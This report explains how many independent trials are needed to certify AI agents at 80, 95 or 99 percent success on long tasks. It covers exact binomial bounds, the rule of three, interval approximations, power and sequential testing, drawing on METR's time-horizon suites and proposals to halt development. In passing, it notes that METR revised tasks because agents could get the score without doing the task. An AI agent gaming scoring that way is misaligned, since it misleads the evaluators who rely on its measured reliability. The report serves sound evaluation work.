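# Sample sizes needed to certify high success rates for AI agents on long tasks

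## What certifying an agent's success rate means

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Evaluators estimate an agent's success rate by giving it tasks and counting how often it succeeds. Tasks that take a skilled person days or weeks are scarce and expensive to build, so evaluators usually have only a small sample of them, which supports only weak claims about the agent's reliability.

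This matters if governments or developers agree to halt AI development once agents can do week-long research tasks, without supervision, with 95 or 99 percent success. Someone would then have to establish whether an agent has reached that level. Agents may already be close to handling week-long tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The account is third-hand, and "can finish" does not specify how often. An agent that finishes half of such tasks would fit that description but would not trigger the halt, while one that finishes 99 in 100 would.

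### Success rate, task length and time horizon

A success rate is the probability that an agent completes, in one attempt, a task drawn at random from a stated population of tasks. For example, if an agent would complete 80 of every 100 week-long research tasks that a laboratory's staff did last year, trying each once, its success rate on those tasks is 80 percent. If the claim is about unsupervised work, a run that a person had to rescue counts as a failure.

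An agent's success rate depends as much on the population of tasks as on the agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks unaided. In October 2026 the rate was 46 percent for tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight hours. It varied more by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. A company that used the same agents mostly to monitor runs would report a much higher success rate. A claim of "95 percent success on research tasks" therefore has no definite meaning unless the tasks are specified.

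The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, notes that its tasks differ from ordinary work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents and very few punish a single mistake. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that readers can learn almost nothing from such contrived tasks about what AI will do to real work. That goes too far, since the tasks do measure success on software work, but he is right that a success rate on them doesn't by itself establish the rate on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks at the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including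 the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Task length is the time a skilled human needs for the task, not the agent's running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. One eight-hour task in METR's suite is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a single long task, because many people could split the work.

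METR sets a task's length from human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average would. The result depends on who is timed. On a handful of METR's own software issues, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's lengths describe a newcomer's hours, so a "week-long" task might take an insider a day, and a halt condition that mentions a week has to specify whose week it means. METR also leaves out failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that accounting for them would lengthen agents' measured horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

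An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is defined the same way. METR estimates both from a curve fitted to results on tasks of all lengths. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite, but its odds were not even on each task of about that length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The population behind a success rate can therefore include many tasks that the agent fails however often it tries.

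### Estimating, certifying and ruling out

Suppose an agent attempts 20 week-long tasks, drawn at random from the agreed population, and completes 19. The natural estimate of its success rate is 95 percent, but a weaker agent could have achieved the same score by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 80 percent would complete at least 19 of 20 tasks about 7 percent of the time.

Certifying an agent at a given success rate means showing that the lower confidence bound on its true success rate is at or above that level. The bound is computed from the test results by a procedure that would give a value below the true rate at least 95 percent of the time if the whole test were repeated many times. An agent that succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts has an observed success rate of 95 percent, but its lower bound is about 78 percent, so the test does not certify it even at 80 percent.

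A test rules out a success rate when the upper confidence bound, the mirror image of the lower one, falls below that rate. With 19 successes in 20, the upper bound is about 99.7 percent, so the test neither certifies nor rules out 99 percent. Someone who wants a halt and someone who opposes it could both cite this result honestly.

Ruling out a high success rate can take far fewer tasks than certifying one. In a test of 20 tasks, two failures are enough to rule out a success rate of 99 percent, and four rule out 95 percent. Even a perfect score can't certify 90 percent, let alone 95, because an agent with a true rate of 90 percent would get all 20 right about 12 times in 100. The difference matters for rules about when to halt development. If an agent succeeds on 19 of the 20 tasks, a rule that halts development when evaluators certify a 95 percent success rate would let it continue, while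 a rule that halts development unless they rule out that rate would stop it.

All these figures assume independent tasks and correct scoring. Published results show the same gap between estimate and proof. METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The data therefore supported a success rate of at least one half on tasks of about 5 hours, and excluded it only on tasks longer than about 66 hours. The upper bound was so imprecise because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. A test suite can set an upper limit on an agent's ability only if it includes tasks the agent fails.

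### What METR's suites contain

A task suite is the fixed set of tasks on which evaluators test agents. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours, supplied 97. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, supplied seven, all rated at eight hours. The other 66 were new tasks of 30 seconds or less, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to hold a password. METR needed these to measure models as old as GPT-2. The longest task in the suite was therefore shorter than a 40-hour work week.

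In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53 others, often because a description was confusing or agents could get the score without doing the task.

| | Suite of March 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with human baselines | 6 | 5 |
| Attempts per agent at each task | about 8 | 6 |

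The number of long tasks more than doubled, while the number that people had been timed on fell by one. METR relies on estimates for the other 26. The first suite had human baselines for 148 of its 169 tasks, but mostly for short ones. Those baselines took more than 800 timed attempts and 2,529 hours. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and on the longer tasks often fewer than half did. Kwa and colleagues are therefore less confident in the lengths given for the long tasks and suspect they are too low.

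Running each of 31 tasks six times gives 186 runs but still samples only 31 tasks. As the GPT-5 results above show, repeating a task that the agent always solves adds little information about tasks it has not seen. The sample for week-long work is smaller still, since those tasks are at most some of the 31. METR itself marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite.

Certifying a success rate also requires tasks drawn at random from a stated population. METR's suites were not drawn this way, and adding more tasks would not fix that. METR acknowledges that it updated its pool without rigid selection criteria, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a later note for METR that the organisation mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two. This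 is a sensible way to keep the suite useful as a yardstick, but it means that a bound computed from the suite applies to tasks like these, and whether research work at a laboratory is similar is a separate question.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. The added tasks help address the worry about realism, but tasks that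 need a human judge are harder to score clearly, and a success rate requires a clear verdict on every attempt.

### Why 50 percent became the headline, and why delegation needs more

METR borrowed its approach from psychological testing, where a standard measure of ability is the difficulty at which a person has an even chance of success. The 50 percent level also suited a small set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues mainly wanted to measure the speed of progress, and they found that the 50 and 80 percent horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 207 and 204 days respectively. The level therefore hardly mattered for the trend, and 50 percent was the easiest to measure. METR explains that results at 99 percent would depend much more on choices of method and on broken tasks.

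The success rate used to measure an agent matters a great deal for judging its usefulness or danger. In the same paper, the 80 percent horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50 percent ones, so an agent with even odds on an eight-hour task would reach 80 percent only on tasks of about one and a half to two hours. In May 2026, after a new METR result had alarmed many readers, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objected that a graph drawn at 50 percent does not address reliability at all, and that nobody had data at 95 or 99 percent. METR agrees that those data are missing.

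Its later note argues for higher success rates on the basis of what people can delegate. A 50 percent horizon does not mean that one can hand over every shorter task. Where failure has serious consequences and a person cannot easily check the result, the agent may need a success rate of 98 percent or more before automating the work is worthwhile. Halving the number of interventions an agent needs would also probably not halve the time spent supervising it, because the remaining failures would be more complicated and take longer to fix.

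If wrong answers are easy to spot, a success rate of one half may be plenty, because a user can run the agent again and keep the attempt that worked. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks "even at 50% reliability" would transform society. A halt condition set at 95 or 99 percent therefore targets agents that people can leave alone with work they will not check, and an agent below that threshold could still do a good deal of harm.

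Existing task suites are least able to certify success rates this high. The METR note estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, while Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 across all lengths. Well under one percent of the tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If two in a hundred were broken, a flawless agent would score 98 percent, and more attempts would not raise its score to 99.

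## How many successes it takes to show 80, 95 or 99 percent

The simplest model of a test assumes that each trial is a new task picked at random from the stated population, that the agent has the same chance of success on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The number of successes then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out that this distribution is unusual in that it often describes the data exactly. Evaluators can therefore compute bounds without approximating. Real test suites don't fully fit the model because some tasks resemble one another and some are broken. Both problems generally increase the number of trials required, so the counts below are minimums.

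### Tests with no failures

The shortest test that can certify an agent is a zero-failure test, which the agent passes only if every trial succeeds. An agent with success rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability pⁿ. To certify 80 percent, the test must be long enough that an agent whose true rate is only 80 percent would pass at most 5 percent of the time. Weaker agents would pass even less often, so evaluators need to check only the borderline case:

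pⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since p is below 1, ln(p) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For 80 percent this is −2.996 / −0.223, or 13.4, so the test needs 14 trials. Thirteen is slightly too few, because an agent with an 80 percent success rate gets 13 out of 13 about 5.5 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 58.4 for 95 percent and 298.1 for 99 percent, so those tests need 59 and 299 trials. The number of trials is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate that the test has to exclude. Going from 95 to 99 percent cuts the allowed failure rate to one fifth and takes about five times as many trials, and 99.9 percent would take 2,995.

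Solving the same formula for the success rate gives a lower confidence bound of 0.05 to the power 1/n after n trials without a failure. For large n, the upper bound on the failure rate is very close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper bound is about 3 percent after 100 trials without a failure and about 1 percent after 300.

The rule is best known in medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has not yet cut a bile duct in 50 operations can't exclude a true rate of 6 percent. Eypasch and colleagues advise using the rule only above 30 trials. Below that it overstates the possible failure rate, which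 errs on the side of caution. After five clean trials, 3/n is 60 percent, while the exact bound is 45 percent. At 20 trials the figures are 15 and 13.9 percent, and at 299 they agree to two decimal places of a percentage point.

People also misread the rule as a forecast, but it bounds the long-run rate. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) warns against treating three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future run. Suppose an agent completes 298 tasks without a failure and its true failure rate is 1 percent, a rate the test narrowly fails to exclude. Over the next 298 tasks, it would fail about three times on average, and more than three times about 35 percent of the time.

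All of these counts put the whole 5 percent risk of error on one side, because certifying a success rate means showing that it is at least that high. Published 95 percent intervals, including METR's, usually put 2.5 percent on each side, which would raise the zero-failure counts to 17, 72 and 368. If an agreement required "95 percent confidence" in a 99 percent success rate without specifying the convention, the parties could differ by 69 trials on how many were needed.

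### Allowing a failure or two

One failure sinks a zero-failure test, and even very reliable agents fail occasionally. Evaluators can decide in advance to tolerate some failures if they also run more trials. With one failure allowed, an agent at rate p can pass in two ways: it succeeds every time, or it fails exactly once, on any of the n trials. The condition becomes

pⁿ + n × pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p) ≤ 0.05

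There is no simple formula for n here, but a computer can try one value after another. For 80 percent, the left side is 5.8 percent at 21 trials and 4.8 percent at 22, so the test needs 22 trials. Each additional failure allowed adds a term to the sum.

| Failures allowed | Trials to certify 80% | Trials to certify 95% | Trials to certify 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 22 | 93 | 473 |
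| 2 | 30 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 37 | 153 | 773 |

*Fewest independent trials that certify each success rate at 95 percent one-sided confidence.*

At 99 percent, allowing one failure adds 174 trials, over half the number needed when no failures are allowed. Allowing a second adds another 155, and a third another 145.

Every passing score in the table is well above the rate it certifies. An agent has to get 92 of 93 right (98.9 percent) to show that it succeeds at least 95 percent of the time, and 28 of 30 (93.3 percent) to show at least 80 percent. An agent that scores exactly 95 percent can't be certified at 95 percent, however long the test, because the lower bound is always below the score.

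Evaluators also have to choose the row before they start. If they plan 299 trials but extend the test to 473 after one failure, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99 percent has about a 7.6 percent chance of passing at either stage, above the promised 5 percent.

### The exact bound for any score

The table covers only pass-or-fail tests planned in advance. For an arbitrary result, such as 19 successes in 20, evaluators need a bound on the success rate that they can compute afterward. The standard one comes from *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934), which was motivated by the observation that a single estimate is of little use without a measure of its reliability.

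An ordinary hypothesis test checks whether the observed result would be surprising if the true success rate were one candidate value. Clopper and Pearson applied this test to every candidate rate and kept those it did not reject. For a lower bound, the test rejects a candidate rate if an agent with that rate would do at least as well as the observed result less than 5 percent of the time.

This procedure produces the bounds given earlier for 19 successes in 20. An agent with a true rate of 70 percent scores 19 or 20 about 0.8 percent of the time, so evaluators can reject 70 percent. At 75 percent the chance is 2.4 percent, still below the 5 percent cutoff, so they can reject that too. At 80 percent it is 6.9 percent, so they cannot reject 80 percent. The lower bound is 78.4 percent, the true rate at which the chance is 5 percent. The upper bound is 99.7 percent, the true rate at which an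 agent would score 19 or lower 5 percent of the time.

With x successes in n trials, the lower bound is the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, which common statistical software computes directly. When x equals n, the bound reduces to the zero-failure formula, 0.05 to the power 1/n.

The method is appealing because it guarantees that the lower bound exceeds the true success rate at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the true rate and number of trials. The bound can be too high only if the agent gets a score so good that, at its true rate, it would do that well less than 5 percent of the time. The rule of three also comes from this method. Tuyl and colleagues showed that no other popular non-Bayesian method produces 3/n.

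### Two approximations that go wrong near 100 percent

Introductory textbooks usually teach a different interval, which takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts a multiple of its standard error. For a one-sided 95 percent bound the multiple is 1.645, so the lower bound is

observed rate − 1.645 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

Statisticians call this the Wald or normal interval. When an agent succeeds in 5 of 5 trials, the observed rate is 1, so the product under the root is zero and the interval has no width, which would imply that the agent never fails. With 19 successes in 20 trials, the upper end of the interval is 103 percent. Reed's *Better Binomial Confidence Intervals* lists avoiding both problems among the advantages of the Clopper–Pearson method.

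Running more trials does not reliably make the textbook confidence interval more accurate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the interval's coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate, rises and falls erratically as the sample grows. The paper's example of a rare event applies directly to reliable agents. If an agent's true failure rate is 0.5 percent, the coverage of a nominal 95 percent interval climbs slowly to 94.5 percent at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2 percent at 592.

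The drop comes from runs with exactly one failure, which make up about 15 percent of 592-trial runs. With 591 trials, the interval from a one-failure run just reaches down to the true rate of 99.5 percent, but with 592 it stops slightly above that rate, so all of these runs miss it. About 5 percent of 592-trial runs have no failures, and they also miss the true rate because their interval has zero width at 100 percent.

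Textbooks try to prevent this with rules of thumb, such as requiring at least five or ten expected failures. For an agent with a 99 percent success rate, that means 500 or 1,000 trials. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5 percent with five expected failures and 92.6 percent with ten.

*Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927) gives a much better approximation. Its interval also relies on the normal curve, but it computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so a perfect score no longer produces a standard error of zero. With n successes in n trials, the lower bound is n / (n + 2.71), where 2.71 is the square of 1.645. For 5 out of 5, this is 65 percent.

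| Result | Textbook normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 64.9% | 54.9% |
| 19 of 20 | 87.0% | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| 31 of 31 | 100% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| 299 of 299 | 100% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

*Lower bounds on the success rate at 95 percent one-sided confidence.*

The small difference between the last two columns changes the result for 19 successes in 20 trials, where Wilson's bound certifies 80 percent and the exact bound does not. An agent whose true rate is 80 percent succeeds in at least 19 of 20 trials 6.9 percent of the time, so Wilson's bound errs more often than the stated 5 percent. With no failures, Wilson's formula would certify 80, 95 and 99 percent after 11, 52 and 268 trials, with false-pass rates of 8.6, 6.9 and 6.8 percent respectively.

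The error is bigger when Wilson's formula is used to rule out a success rate. With 19 successes in 20 trials, its upper bound is 98.9 percent, which would rule out a 99 percent success rate. But an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time has at least one failure in 20 trials about 18 percent of the time, so a government that relied on the formula to show that an agent was less reliable than that could be wrong that often.

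Brown and colleagues nonetheless recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian alternative for samples of up to 40, and a simplified version of Wilson's interval for larger ones. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95 percent, so it is wider than it needs to be. That view is reasonable for describing a proportion in a survey, where an interval that misses the true value slightly too often does no more harm than one that is slightly too wide.

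Several statisticians who commented on the article disagreed. George Casella objected that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta rejected the premise that covering the true value too often is as bad as covering it too rarely. They also showed that guaranteeing coverage can add little to an interval's length. In samples of 25, two refined intervals that never fall below 95 percent coverage were at most 0.025 longer than the shortest of the intervals that Brown and colleagues favoured.

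The commentators have the better case when it comes to certifying agents. If a rule can halt a company's work based on a test with a stated 5 percent error rate, the actual error rate should be at most 5 percent, and some regulators already require exact intervals for this reason. The complaint that exact intervals are wasteful applies mainly to two-sided intervals for middling success rates. In a zero-failure test of 299 trials, an agent with a true success rate of 99 percent passes 4.95 percent of the time, so almost nothing is wasted. Brown and colleagues themselves note that one-sided intervals behave differently, because the skewness of the distribution can cause more error than its discreteness does. The exact method is the safer default, and the counts in this report use it.

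### What five or thirty-one long tasks can certify

A developer might well announce results on only a handful of week-long tasks. If an agent completes 5 out of 5, the exact lower bound on its success rate is 55 percent, so it could still fail almost half of such tasks. Five is the smallest number of trials that can certify a 50 percent success rate, the level METR uses for its headline horizon. Certifying 80 percent would take 14 successes without a failure, nine more than this agent has.

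METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If we generously treat them as independent draws from the right population, with one attempt at each, a perfect score would certify a success rate of 90.8 percent, so no result on these tasks could certify 95. The bound drops to 86 percent with one failure, 81 with two, and below 80 with three. Under these assumptions, the suite can certify 80 percent success on long tasks for an agent that gets at least 29 right.

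Adding shorter tasks would not make it possible to certify the higher success rates on long tasks. An agent that solved all 228 tasks in the suite would have a lower bound of 98.7 percent, still short of 99, and that bound would apply to a mix of tasks, most of which take people less than a working day.

### Why ruling out is so much cheaper

A single failure in a few trials can rule out a very high success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent has only a 4.9 percent chance of failing at least once in five trials. If evaluators plan five trials and see one failure, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate is 98.98 percent, just below 99. Certifying a 99 percent rate at the same confidence level takes at least 299 trials without a failure.

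| Failures seen | Rules out 80% in up to | Rules out 95% in up to | Rules out 99% in up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never | 5 trials |
| 2 | 2 trials | 7 trials | 35 trials |
| 3 | 4 trials | 16 trials | 82 trials |

*Longest planned test in which a given number of failures rules out each success rate, at 95 percent one-sided confidence.*

One failure in six trials does not rule out a 99 percent success rate, because an agent with that rate fails at least once in six trials 5.9 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent cutoff. A single failure never rules out 95 percent, because the upper bound is exactly 95 percent when the test is one failed trial and higher when there are more trials.

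When testing for high success rates, one failure provides much more evidence than one success. A success is only about 1.04 times as likely from an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time as from one that succeeds 95 percent of the time, while a failure is five times as likely from the 95 percent agent. It therefore takes about 39 successes to offset the evidence from one failure.

The number of trials needed to rule out a success rate depends on how far below it the agent's true rate is. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has about a two-in-three chance of failing at least once in five trials, so five trials would usually be enough to rule out 99 percent. An agent at 98 percent would pass all five trials nine times out of ten, and distinguishing it from a 99 percent agent takes hundreds of trials, whether the aim is to confirm 99 percent or rule it out. Ruling out a rate based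 on one failure in five trials is also unreliable, because a broken task might have caused the failure.

If an agent fails long tasks fairly often, evaluators can show with a handful of good tasks that it falls short of 99 percent. As agents improve, failures become rare, and evaluators have to rely on successes, which take many more tasks to provide strong evidence.

### Three hundred tasks in each length bracket

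Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time horizon paper, estimates in a METR note that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks per length bracket. He gives no derivation, but the figure almost exactly matches the 299 trials that the zero-failure formula requires. Each bracket needs its own tasks because a time horizon is a claim about a particular task length. Three hundred successes with no failures on one-hour tasks would certify 99 percent on one-hour tasks but, without further assumptions, would show nothing about week-long ones. Five brackets would call for about 1,500 tasks.

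By the same formula, if the agent makes no mistakes, a 95 percent horizon would take at least 59 tasks per bracket and an 80 percent horizon at least 14. An agent whose true success rate is 99 percent gets all 300 tasks right only about 5 percent of the time and would typically fail around three. With 297 successes in 300, the lower bound is 97.4 percent and the upper bound 99.7. Three hundred tasks are therefore enough to estimate a success rate near 99 percent, which is what METR needs for a measurement. To certify the agent at 99 percent, evaluators would need 773 tasks if it failed three. Otherwise, they would need an agent whose true rate is noticeably above 99 percent.

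Kwa insists on a diverse task suite because a narrow one could miss the type of task on which an agent would fail in actual use. The same arithmetic applies here. If an agent succeeds at everything except one kind of task that makes up 1 percent of the work, a random sample of 300 tasks has a 95 percent chance of including at least one task of that kind. A random sample of 31 has a 73 percent chance of including none, in which case the agent would get a perfect score.

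## Passing capable agents, failing weak ones and stopping early

The trial counts above protect against certifying an agent that falls short of the required success rate. However, zero-failure tests also often reject agents that meet the requirement. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent has only about a 55 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, so the shortest test that can certify a 95 percent success rate would reject it nearly half the time.

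### False passes and false fails

A test gives a false pass when it certifies an agent whose true success rate is below the required level, and a false fail when it does not certify one whose true rate is above that level. The 5 percent error rate behind the earlier counts limits only false passes. Power is the chance of certifying an agent whose true rate is above the required level, or 100 percent minus the false-fail rate. It depends on how far above the level the agent's true rate is, so evaluators have to specify a true rate when they set a target for power.

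A perfect test for a 95 percent success rate would pass every agent at or above that rate and fail every agent below it. In the 59-trial test, an agent with a true success rate of 90 percent has a 0.2 percent chance of passing, and one at the required 95 percent has a 5 percent chance. The chance of passing is still only 17 percent for an agent at 97 percent and 30 percent for one at 98 percent. An agent needs a true success rate of 99.9 percent to pass 94 percent of the time.

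The zero-failure tests for other levels also often fail agents that exceed the required success rate. An agent with a 90 percent success rate has only a 23 percent chance of passing the 14-trial test for 80 percent, and an agent with a 99.5 percent success rate has only a 22 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test for 99 percent.

Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence against an agent. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, calls a result "inconclusive" when it neither certifies nor rules out the required success rate. In its example, an agent that must reach 85 percent scores 90 percent, which is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials but a pass after 200.

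### Allowing failures to gain power

The longer tests that tolerate a few failures have more power than the zero-failure test at the same false-pass rate. The table compares them for certifying a 95 percent success rate.

| True success rate | 59 trials, no failures | 93 trials, up to 1 | 124 trials, up to 2 | 153 trials, up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 97% | 17% | 23% | 28% | 32% |
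| 98% | 30% | 44% | 55% | 63% |
| 99% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 93% |
| 99.5% | 74% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

*Chance that an agent passes each test.*

For an agent with a true success rate of 99 percent, the first 34 extra trials add 21 percentage points of power, the next 31 add 11 and the next 29 add 6. Evaluators who want at least 90 percent power for such an agent need 153 trials, about two and a half times as many as the zero-failure test requires.

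The number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the agent's true success rate and the required one. For 90 percent power, a normal approximation gives about 320 trials for an agent with a true rate of 98 percent and about 830 for one at 97 percent. An agent that only just meets a requirement is therefore unlikely to pass any test of practical size.

METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If they were independent draws, 29 successes would certify a success rate of at least 80 percent. An agent with a true success rate of 95 percent would pass this test about 80 percent of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 90 percent would pass about 39 percent of the time.

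### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

All these tests fix the number of trials in advance, although the answer is often obvious earlier. Abraham Wald, a statistician working on wartime quality control, developed the sequential probability ratio test, which stops when the evidence is strong enough in either direction.

Evaluators first choose two success rates to tell apart, here 95 and 99 percent, and the errors they will accept. To match the 124-trial test, they might accept a 5 percent chance of passing an agent at 95 percent and a 13 percent chance of failing one at 99. They then track the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be from the 99 percent agent than from the 95 percent one. It starts at 1 and changes after every trial:

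after a success, multiply by 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.042

after a failure, multiply by 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2

Wald's rule compares the ratio with two boundaries:

pass if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.13) / 0.05 = 17.4

fail if the ratio falls to 0.13 / (1 − 0.05) = 0.137

While the result is between the boundaries, the evaluators run another trial. The agent passes at trial 70 if it has had no failures, at trial 110 if it has had one and at trial 150 if it has had two. It fails if its second failure comes by trial 31, its third by trial 71 or its fourth by trial 111.

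Wald also found a simple approximation for the average length of the test. For an agent at 99 percent, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.0247 per trial. Its final value is ln(17.4), or 2.86, with probability 0.87 and ln(0.137), or −1.99, with probability 0.13, for an average of 2.23. Dividing 2.23 by 0.0247 gives about 90 trials. The same calculation for an agent at 95 percent gives about 42. The fixed test takes 124 trials in both cases, so stopping early appears to shorten the test by 27 and 66 percent, respectively.

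Those estimates overstate the savings. The approximation assumes that the ratio stops exactly on a boundary, but each failure divides the ratio by five, often taking it well below the lower boundary. An exact calculation over every possible path gives averages of about 101 trials for the agent with a 99 percent success rate and 57 for the agent at 95 percent. The test also passes 93 percent of agents at 99 percent, more than planned, so the 153-trial test is the fairer comparison. If evaluators stop that test as soon as its result is settled, it takes about 149 trials on average for the stronger agent and 79 for the weaker one. Wald's test therefore needs around 30 percent fewer trials, a useful reduction when each trial is a week-long task. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates has a lower average at either of the two chosen success rates.

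The sequential test's false-pass rate is slightly too high at 5.2 percent because Wald's boundaries are also approximate. Raising the upper boundary from 17.4 to 20 guarantees a rate of at most 5 percent but delays each passing point by three trials.

The test also has no maximum number of trials. About 9 percent of agents with a 99 percent success rate would still be undecided after 150 trials, as would about 21 percent of agents with a 97.5 percent success rate, where the effects of successes and failures on the ratio cancel out on average. Evaluators with a limited stock of tasks can set a cap and treat an undecided agent as not certified. This never adds false passes, but it reduces the test's power somewhat.

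Reports of such a test's error rates need to state which error each rate limits. *AgentAssay* uses Wald's test to check whether an agent still meets a requirement after a change, starting from the assumption that the agent does. Its 5 percent error rate therefore limits the chance of failing a good agent, and its example allows a 10 percent chance of passing one that has become worse. The example also overstates the savings. It gives an average of 34 trials for an agent whose success rate has fallen from 90 to 80 percent, but the framework's own formula gives about 54.

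### Looking at the score after every trial

Computing the ordinary exact bound after each trial and stopping once it reaches 95 percent is a simpler way to seek the same savings, but it makes an agent with a true rate of exactly 95 percent more likely to pass as trials continue. The agent passes once it reaches the certifying count for its number of failures, such as 93 trials with one failure. Its chance of having passed is 4.8 percent by trial 59, 7.5 percent by trial 93, 9.3 percent by trial 124 and 11.7 percent by trial 181. With no limit on the number of trials, it would be certain to pass eventually.

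The exact bound limits the error only for a single look planned in advance. If evaluators check repeatedly and stop as soon as the agent passes, each additional look gives it another chance to pass by luck. The effect can be much larger when evaluators compare several models. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and examined it 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5 percent produced at least one false claim about the ranking in 30 to 51 percent of runs.

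A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one after each trial, constructed so that all of them hold at once at least 95 percent of the time. Evaluators can therefore check the results whenever they like and stop for any reason.

The construction can start from the same likelihood ratio as Wald's test. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) treats this ratio as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on each trial that the agent will succeed. Each success multiplies the wealth by 0.99 / 0.95, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.05. If the true success rate is 95 percent, the average multiplier is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, so the game is fair, and the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. If it does reach 20, the evaluators can therefore certify 95 percent with a false-pass rate of at most 5 percent,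 no matter how often they looked. To get a lower bound instead of a single verdict, they play a separate game against each candidate rate and take the lowest rate whose game has not yet reached 20.

The guarantee holds only if an agent below the required success rate never has a chance of success above that rate on the next trial, whatever its earlier results. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their software on 8,000 simulated agents with a true success rate of exactly 80 percent, the level being tested, and ran 500 trials for each. Across six bet sizes, at most 4.71 percent of the agents received a false certificate at any point.

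The price of unlimited looking is a longer record at each number of failures:

| Failures so far | One planned look | Valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 trials | 73 trials |
| 1 | 93 trials | 113 trials |
| 2 | 124 trials | 153 trials |
| 3 | 153 trials | 193 trials |

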